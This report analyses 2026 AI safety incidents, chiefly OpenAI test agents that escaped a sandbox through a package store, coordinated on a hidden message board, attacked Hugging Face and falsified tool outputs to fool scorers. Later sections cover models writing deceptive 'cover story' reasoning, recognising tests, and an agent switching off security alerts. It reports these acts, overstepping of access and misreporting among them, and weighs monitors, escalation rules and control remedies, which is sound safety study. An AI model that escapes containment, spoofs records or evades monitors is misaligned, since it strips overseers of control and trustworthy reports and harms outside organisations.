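Reports should also show how strong the evidence is. Takáts's problem arises partly because a bank can't fit everything it knows into a short report, so strong and weak suspicions look alike to the government. If the safety team in the example ranked its 68 flags accurately, the chief executive could read the 26 most serious and lose much less by leaving the rest unread. The ranking's accuracy depends on the test used to produce it, so the team would still need to check the ranking against known cases.

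## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July. By then agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages for more than two months. A team at OpenAI had seen some of this in May, and the company's monitoring had raised two alarms before the break-in.

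Most of what outsiders know about who knew what comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), released on 26 August. OpenAI identifies the staff only by role, so readers can often tell that somebody knew a fact but not who.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' usual safeguards for the test and relied on the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

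The sandbox had one deliberate opening, which let agents install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many agents used the same login, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could leave files in the same place.

Many of the exercises were also impossible. The test's creators estimated the share at 30% to 40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. An agent with an impossible exercise and a lot of time has little left to try except cheating, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI describes looking into this only after the incident, so the people who launched the runs may not have known how many agents they were giving impossible exercises.

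### May: the first messages

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't access. It left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. From the next day, other agents came across such notes and added their own, until Artifactory was working as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

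OpenAI's systems recorded this, but at first nobody seems to have read the records. The company already had AI monitors that examined models' chains of thought, but it used them mainly on coding agents, not on research work. Staff could have found the messages with these monitors, so the evidence was undelivered rather than missing.

Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, although the agents were meant to work alone. The team also saw agents reaching the internet from the sandbox, which they weren't supposed to do. OpenAI's technical report doesn't identify the team or explain what it concluded or whom it told.

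The team may have thought it was looking at ordinary reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. OpenAI calls this a common problem and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has observed. A researcher who sees reward hacking every week could easily treat this case like the rest, much as Aloha's maintenance staff got used to corrosion. The evidence would then count as mistaken in the team's case and undelivered in the case of any leader the team didn't tell.

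### 27 June: the run continues

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

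The alarm worked, and the responders were largely right about what was happening, but they misjudged how much it mattered. They had two plausible excuses. Hackers scan networks, so in a hacking test the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The responders also seem not to have known that the agents had become administrators the day before, since OpenAI reports finding the unauthorised account only on 5 July.

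For the on-call staff, the evidence was therefore probably mistaken. It would count as overridden if they understood that the agents were out of bounds and thought the results were worth the risk, but OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The word "advised" also doesn't specify who made the decision. If a manager heard only that the run could safely continue, the evidence was both undelivered and mistaken for that manager.

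### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

The agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found the unauthorised administrator account and software that let agents run commands on the system. They took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version the next day. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

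OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Responders had identified the board eight days before the compromise was discovered. Either nobody told the leaders about it, or somebody did and they didn't see why it mattered. OpenAI's wording suggests that the evidence never reached them, because it says even the board's existence was not apparent to them.

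The gap affected what OpenAI repaired. Its staff treated the compromise as a software flaw and fixed the flaw. Anyone who knew about the board would also have had to ask why the agents were cooperating and whether they would do it again. During the weeks when the board and the internet access were available, OpenAI had trained the research model that later led the attack. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages but didn't change what the model had learned. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as the run went on.

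Confidence in the rebuilt sandbox was also mistaken. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory failed, but another succeeded less than 36 hours later. Three failures are weak evidence that the sandbox was secure, because a method that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

OpenAI was also about to run at least tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one would succeed is

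1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000

or about 86%. The real agents weren't independent, because one that found a way out could tell the others.

Some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, so evidence about them was missing. This might have counted as one of Downer's epistemic accidents in April, but not by July, because agents had already got through the sandbox in May and taken over Artifactory in June.

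### 8 to 20 July: how OpenAI found out

Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July and had set up a new message board by that evening. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face by combining software flaws with login details left exposed online. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI could have learned who was responsible from its own logs. Hugging Face had already called in the FBI by the time OpenAI understood who was responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

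Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research network, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alarm that led to the discovery. A security tool flagged the activity on 19 July, when agents were again taking over systems in the network. Within three hours of the alert, the agents had also obtained credentials belonging to the tool. OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

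On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack on its own systems, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its investigation. The programmer Simon Willison calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected the parts almost by chance.

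OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. By contrast, it told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had still given the exact date of the Hugging Face attack.

The only regular updates to executives that the technical report mentions came after responders had worked out the scope of the incident. The report doesn't give the date when the chief executive or the Safety Advisory Group first heard about the message board, so outsiders can't tell whether either knew of it when the tests resumed.

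### What METR and Redwood examined

The three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

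Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce a correct answer to any exercise. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

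Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried. A company therefore can't count on its agents to report one another, even when they recognise that something is wrong.

The figures for the message board are fairly reliable. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and identified the likely author of 99, so their transcripts probably cover nearly all the agents that used the board. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on an AI model's reading of very long transcripts.

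Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise transcripts, although the model had taken part in the attack. They had little alternative, since three people couldn't read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode failed to make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

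The researchers' first two visits also show how much findings can depend on who selects the evidence. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the messages about the attack. The researchers pointed out the gap, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They learned only on this last visit that agents had successfully falsified records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending access, but if it had kept to the original two days, the published report would have lacked one of its most important findings.

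OpenAI also limited the researchers to examining how agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the messages in May, the takeover of its own systems on 19 July, the quality of its safeguards and the way it investigated. The researchers therefore couldn't check whom the internal team told in May, why the run continued on 27 June or what the leaders knew on 7 July, and the public has only OpenAI's account of these points.

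The researchers also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that, while drafting the report, they were aware it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their findings.

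### Two accounts of the falsified records

Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Agents had learned to interfere with the part of the sandbox that runs their commands. A transcript could then show one command while the computer ran another, or show an output that the agent had invented. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then waited, but the command finished immediately and printed "SPOOFTEST".

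All the examples found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The 7% figure is probably too low, because the search missed some cases and more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find.

OpenAI reports that its models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs. But it says none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the other account, since the transcripts containing the false outputs came from OpenAI.

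The two statements may concern different events. OpenAI makes its claim in a passage mostly about cheating during training, whereas Wijk and colleagues studied the July tests. OpenAI's monitors may also read a different log, but the researchers describe their transcripts as the real record that a scorer would probably have used, which makes this second explanation less likely.

OpenAI may also have meant only that no agent managed to rewrite a log afterwards. Wijk and colleagues agree with that for the period they studied, in which many agents tried and none appeared to succeed. The log would then accurately record what the sandbox returned, even though that output was false. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same weakness. The researchers couldn't settle the matter because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out and weren't there to check its claims.

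An accurate record of a false output still gives a safety team mistaken evidence. A monitor that read only commands and outputs could have treated the false output as genuine, but one that also read the chain of thought would have been much more likely to detect the trick, because the agents wrote openly about it and the transcript showed the steps to set it up.

### The employees' warnings

The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives dismissed warnings from two employees. If so, some of the evidence reached the executives but didn't change the decision.

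The newspaper's report is compatible with OpenAI's statement that the message board was "not apparent" to its leaders, because the statement covers only those in charge of incident response in the days around 5 July. An executive elsewhere in the company could have heard about the board earlier.

It is harder to say whether the evidence was overridden, because the executives may have thought the employees were exaggerating. The warnings might also have been about weak monitoring in general, without mentioning that agents had already reached the internet. To classify the warnings, an investigator would need their text, their dates and some record of why the executives rejected them.

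OpenAI's technical report doesn't discuss any warnings to executives. In it, OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles alignment incidents in training and testing. If employees did explain the danger to an executive beforehand, hindsight is a poor defence for that executive, though it is a reasonable one for a team that saw one odd message in May. For now, the warnings are only a possible case of overridden evidence.

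### What OpenAI's remedies would have changed

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But the plan in OpenAI's technical report matches the breaks in July fairly closely.

| Remedy | Break it addresses | Would it alone have prevented the break-in? |
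| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger sandboxes and network controls | Mistaken trust in the sandbox | Probably, if the controls had held |
| Automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences | Missing evidence about unknown flaws | Only if they had found the flaws first |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of research work | Undelivered evidence in unread logs | No, because staff still had to act on the alert |
| Pausing if staff can't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes | Mistaken judgement on 27 June | Probably not, because tests could resume with the danger still in place |
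| Tools to shut down a whole type of test | None, though they make it faster to act on a decision | No |
| Fixed triggers for escalation and named people to respond | Undelivered evidence between staff and leaders | Possibly, if the leaders had understood it |
| Alignment training and audits of internal models | Missing evidence about the model's tendencies, and the tendencies themselves | Possibly, but nobody has shown it |

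Stronger containment is the remedy most likely to work even when nobody knows what the agents are doing. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and now requires high-risk code to run behind two separate layers of network controls. These changes close the route the agents took. On 9 July, network controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet directly, so it went through Artifactory instead. The two layers help only if there is no other route around them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

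Automated attacks on the defences could reveal such routes before the agents find them. In this incident, the attacks would have had to reveal several unknown flaws in Artifactory within a few weeks, which is possible with a strong model but not reliable. If the search had found nothing, staff could also have come to trust the sandbox more.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI improved its methods for detecting this behaviour by studying the incident, and a monitor is likely to do better on the case that shaped it than on a new one. The company also doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised that week. Even a correct alert would have gone to people in much the same position as the on-call staff on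 27 June.

OpenAI now expects safety, security and research staff who get an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff could let the run continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it, because the agents were misusing Artifactory and nobody could honestly have shown that the alert was false.

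A pause alone would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused some tests after the compromise on 5 July, and the break-in happened after it restarted them. The people who approved the restart needed to know about the message board, and a rule about pausing wouldn't have given them that information. Such a rule would also be too slow to stop a theft that had already begun. The agents first obtained secret credentials from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and had posted them on their message board 26 minutes later. The rule is more useful against trouble that builds up over days, as this did, provided staff under pressure to finish a test don't become too willing to dismiss alerts as false.

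Faster shutdown tools would have shortened the response on 19 July, but they would not have helped three weeks earlier, when staff decided not to stop the run.

Escalation rules would have had the most time to work. OpenAI plans to set triggers for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and to specify which teams must respond. If the team that saw the message board in May had been required to report it, the leaders would have had about 46 days to investigate. They could have kept the model away from the shared package store or stopped rewarding it for misusing such a store. But they would have had to recognise that a few odd messages mattered, which the responders who knew more on 27 June failed to do.

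Better alignment training could reduce the number of agents that try to escape. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software from its public products. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, there would have been about seven instead of 700. However, a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract files. OpenAI also built this test only after the break-in, so by 7 July nobody had measured how likely the research model was to attack.

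None of these measures would stop an executive who understood a warning and carried on. OpenAI promises to clarify who can pause or end a test, which should help responders, but the same executives would still be in charge of those responders. OpenAI could also require anyone who rejects a warning to send a written reason to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could then intervene.

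## Which kind dominates in frontier AI development

The Hugging Face incident involved missing, mistaken and undelivered evidence within about ten weeks, and perhaps a warning that executives overrode. One incident isn't enough to tell which of these is the industry's main problem. A longer list of incidents wouldn't be enough either, because people can mean different things by "dominates".

The dominant kind may be the most frequent, the most harmful or the one most worth repairing next. If a company skips a hundred tests that would have found nothing and loses one report that would have stopped a disastrous release, missing evidence is the most frequent kind, but undelivered evidence does the most harm. The best repair also depends on how much time and money it takes and how likely it is to work. If an escalation rule would prevent three serious failures and take a month to write, while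 a better test might prevent ten but take five years to invent, the company should write the rule first.

### Why counting incidents misleads

Investigators find overlooked warnings easily because an unread email has a date and a recipient. Missing evidence leaves no such record. Mistaken evidence looks like good evidence until something fails, and if nothing does, the company may never discover that it was wrong.

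In a hypothetical industry, 100 failures occur, of which 50 involve missing evidence, 30 mistaken evidence and 20 undelivered evidence. Outsiders learn of 5% of the failures involving missing evidence, 20% of those involving mistaken evidence and 60% of those involving undelivered evidence. On average, they would know of 2.5, 6 and 12 cases respectively, so undelivered evidence would make up 59% of known failures but only 20% of all failures. Dividing each count by its detection rate would give the true numbers, but nobody knows these rates for the real AI industry.

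Incident totals also depend on who is counting. In May 2026, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ITPro reported in November, alleges 80 incidents at that company alone. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than a careless rival, so ranking companies by disclosed incidents would penalize them for searching thoroughly.

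Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and investigators could borrow it. Two teams search the same records independently. If one finds 40 incidents, the other finds 60 and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 60 / 20 = 120

The teams have found 80 different incidents between them, so about 40 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same obvious cases. It also covers only incidents that left a record, so it excludes dangers nobody tested for.

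### Six cases from 2026

The table applies the three diagnostic questions to six cases. The last column is a judgement that the companies might dispute, and some entries would change if more of their internal records became public.

| Case | Decision maker and safety question | What happened to the evidence | Classification (this report's judgement) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI's incident-response leaders: would agents break out again after the restart? | Responders knew about the message board, but the leaders apparently didn't, and they trusted the repair | Undelivered and mistaken |
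| Medicare breach, June | Australian ministers: had an AI agent broken into a government system? | OpenAI had documented the breach 29 days before it told Australia | Undelivered |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations, from April | Staff approving the tests: could the models reach real systems? | Nobody seems to have noticed the faulty configuration, and logs of earlier breaches may have gone unread | Missing and mistaken at first, later probably undelivered |
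| METR's 44 incidents, including some at Meta and Google | Legislators before May: how often do agents defy their users? | METR drew on extensive non-public information from four companies | Undelivered, where an incident wasn't already public |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Staff approving the run: could the model reach the internet? | Nobody had noticed a gap in the network filtering, but an alert arrived within minutes of the breach | Missing and mistaken beforehand, then delivered |
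| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's executives: was the model safe enough to release? | Internal tests found a problem, and the executives held the model back | None, because the evidence arrived and they acted on it |

Undelivered evidence appears in four rows, mistaken evidence in three and missing evidence in two. We would expect the same order if the counts reflected only how easy each kind is to find.

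Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The classification of such breaches changes over time because the first one creates evidence. Staff who approved a test in April may have had no sign that the configuration was wrong, but those who approved a later one could have checked what the models had already done. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes a further Anthropic report from October, in which models exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and got around limits on their access to data. Anthropic called the impact limited. It also concluded that a model can exceed its instructions even when each step looks harmless, which makes such cases hard to detect for a monitor that examines one step at a time.

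By the incident of 20 September, OpenAI had improved one part of the path, but another part still failed. A research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. A person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, according to Business Today. In July, OpenAI had taken 12 days after the agents returned to the internet to find out what they had done. But the kill switch that should have stopped the model failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Anyone who had counted on the switch was relying on mistaken evidence, which a faster alert could not correct.

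GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of the six cases. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI shelved the release it had planned for October. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) reports that in November the company announced it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. The case shows that the whole path from test to decision can work when a test finds a fairly clear problem. Such a case would normally be missing from a list of incidents, because nothing went wrong after the decision.

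### An immature science

The argument that missing evidence dominates begins with how developers make models. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios that developers can't design a model's specific behaviours as they can with ordinary software and are "sort of growing it". Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) reports that developers therefore test a model much as they would a person, by giving it a task and watching. They have little theory for predicting what it will do in situations they didn't try.

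Each new generation of AI models can also make old evidence obsolete. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI gave "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as one reason it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects new capabilities to appear soon but can't say what they will be. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he acknowledged that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

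Missing evidence is almost certainly the most frequent kind, since the number of questions nobody has investigated is unlimited. For the same reason, its frequency doesn't mean much. A decision maker who knows about a gap can wait, as OpenAI did when it couldn't rule out that Astra was dangerous. A gap does the most harm when someone takes it for a sign of safety, which makes the evidence mistaken as well as missing.

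The events of 2026 also provide a practical objection. OpenAI didn't need a theory of deep learning to read its own logs or tell its leaders that agents were using a message board, nor did Anthropic need one to check a test's network settings.

Advocates of better science can reply that people need some idea of how models come to misbehave to know which logs matter. The team that saw odd messages in May might have reacted differently if it had expected training to reward agents for cooperating. This argument is fair for May but weaker for late June, when the on-call staff knew that agents were already moving into other parts of the network.

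### Models that mislead their testers

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) supports the argument that mistaken evidence dominates. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who told her that some unreleased models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story", a false chain of thought meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

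The report doesn't name the models involved or say how often they did this. The anonymous employees may know a great deal, but outsiders can't check whether they were all referring to the same few transcripts. Public statements are consistent with their accounts, though. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was both more capable and better at avoiding monitoring.

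Researchers who recognise a cover story know that they lack good evidence about the model's aims, so for them the evidence is missing. An executive who still trusts the model's written reasoning has mistaken evidence. The worst cases are cover stories that nobody has recognised, which Mills's sources couldn't have described to her.

On 3 December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described how the company tests for misalignment and where its methods fall short. OpenAI says each generation of models is better at recognising tests. Stronger models notice inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real, anonymised conversations if its simulated tools respond inconsistently, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

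The most informative evidence in OpenAI's account comes from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations recorded in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better in tests than in real use. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real situations.

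The models' success depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. The tests were matched only approximately to real cases, and six models is a small sample.

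An executive who relied on this test would have been too worried about the models, which costs the company money but doesn't endanger anyone. The result isn't very reassuring about future models, however. Suppose a model guesses the right purpose in 60% of attempts and the wrong one in the rest. With the success rates above, its score would be

0.6 × 61.3 + 0.4 × 22.8 = 45.9%

If its successor guessed right 90% of the time and otherwise behaved the same, it would score 57.5%. Better guesses about the tester would have raised the score by almost 12 points, which the developers could easily mistake for progress in safety.

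OpenAI's tests still find problems. When the company gave auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures, the agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Mistaken evidence is therefore not yet widespread enough to make testing useless. But these audits provide little evidence of what the same agents would miss in a model better at hiding its failures.

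### Outsiders who hear last

Boards, governments and the public depend on the companies for most of their evidence, and in 2026 they often got it late. After Mills's report appeared, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for the public to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, he had asked OpenAI about its incidents, and the company refused to answer.

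Some executives may also soften what they tell outsiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September to raise the alarm, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

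OpenAI's new outside assessors won't entirely close this gap. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, as thezvi noted. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A legislator would then know the report was missing something, but not what it was.

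Safety evidence can also fail to reach people inside a company even when no employee conceals it. One OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat system, and it interpreted this to include notifications from the monitors. The agent may have been trying to help.

The main objection is that outsiders already have plenty of warnings. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories included Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said delaying action until the following year would be "absolutely indefensible", which suggests he thought Congress knew enough to act.

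This objection holds for general warnings, which Congress may have understood and set aside. But a legislator who wants to write a rule needs to know which systems did what, under which safeguards and how often. The 1,386 signatures show only that many informed people are worried. The specific evidence remained undelivered.

### Warnings and competition

Perhaps every kind of ignorance matters less than the fact that executives understand the danger and carry on. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, is one of the best-placed critics of the company's conduct. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to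 The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power and aviation, where several independent protections prevent a single fault from causing a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

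Robinson's essay only partly fits the idea of overridden evidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his description of a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". An executive who sincerely but wrongly believes that his staff can fix any problem in time has not understood the danger, so his is a case of mistaken evidence. Robinson also called for new science before companies build significantly more capable systems, which supports the case for missing evidence.

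Staff accounts differ on whether executives understand the evidence. Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, which suggests that the executives don't receive the evidence or don't understand it. Coxon described executives who understand it well enough to be afraid. Both accounts may be true of different people, but only the executives Coxon described could be overriding evidence they understand.

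Competition is the most general argument for overriding. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry in which many people want a slowdown but no company can risk stopping alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated.

An invented game shows how much this argument depends on what the companies believe. Two companies each decide whether to stop or continue. Each company that continues creates a danger that causes each of the two an average loss of x. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company.

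| | The other company stops | The other company continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It stops | 3 | −x |
| It continues | 4 − x | 1 − 2x |

If x is 0.5, continuing is better whatever the other company does. A company that continues gets 3.5 instead of 3 if the other stops, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other continues. Both companies therefore continue and get 0, although both would get 3 by stopping. If x is 2, stopping is always better, so there is no dilemma. The better choice switches from continuing to stopping when x is 1.

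Executives who believe that x is 0.5 when it is really 2 would say competition had trapped them, but their actual problem would be mistaken evidence, and better evidence would lead each of them to stop. However, x includes only the companies' own losses. If most of the harm would fall on other people, x could stay below 1 even when the danger to the world is enormous. An executive might then fully understand the danger and still continue, and only an agreement or a law would change the outcome.

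OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and gave up a planned release, which counts against the simplest version of the claim. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

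These pauses followed incidents or clear test results, and both companies then continued developing more powerful models. Fortune (2026) noted in September that they were reportedly doing so while still investigating what had gone wrong. Strong evidence seems able to delay a particular training run or release, but nothing public shows that it has persuaded either company not to develop the next generation of models.

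California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth ahead of safety. If the case reaches discovery, the documents each side must hand over could be some of the best evidence of who received which warnings and why they rejected them. Until then, overriding of warnings is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to distinguish from optimism.

### How the answer depends on who decides

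Staff on call for incidents are most exposed to mistaken evidence. They can see the alert but have limited time to interpret it. In June, at least one OpenAI team drew the wrong conclusion from largely accurate information.

Executives at leading companies are harder to classify, but mistaken evidence is probably the most harmful kind for them. They receive more evidence than anyone outside, can order more tests and have sometimes stopped when a danger was plain, but they see no reason to stop if they trust a weak test or a repaired sandbox. Undelivered evidence could be more harmful if the employees who call executives out of touch are mostly describing reports that never reached them.

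Undelivered evidence probably matters most for boards, though the public evidence for this is fairly limited and comes largely from Toner's account of OpenAI's old board.

The main problem for legislators and the public has also been undelivered evidence about specific incidents. They need less technical detail about test results than executives do, but legislators can't write sensible rules about incidents they have never heard of.

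Undelivered evidence is the kind most worth fixing next, even for executives whose bigger problem is mistaken evidence. Companies already know how to preserve logs, name someone to receive reports and tell affected outsiders promptly. In September, OpenAI showed that it could get an alert to a person within minutes. Better delivery also helps reveal mistaken evidence, since the people running a test are often the first to notice that it doesn't work. But a company that fixed only delivery would still be sending its executives unreliable results.

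### What changes as models improve

Inside companies, better AI monitors could reduce undelivered evidence, because they can read far more logs than people can. But they could also fail to pass evidence on themselves. The agent that switched off security alerts did so because it misunderstood an instruction, but a more capable agent might do so deliberately.

The problem could get worse for people outside the companies. Mills reports a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. This would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also mean fewer system cards and no reports from ordinary users. The Anthropic spokesperson is right that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and outsiders would find a secret model harder to check.

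Mistaken evidence is likely to become more important. If models recognise more tests and write down less of their reasoning, a clean result will be weaker evidence of safety than it is now. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further. He also thinks AI will help with monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up if training accelerates.

Missing evidence will probably grow too, though people will notice it only gradually. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for over a year before a new model began producing groundbreaking answers. Researchers happened to be testing that ability, but they could miss an equally sudden improvement in an ability they weren't testing, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own training.

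### Pachocki's common limits

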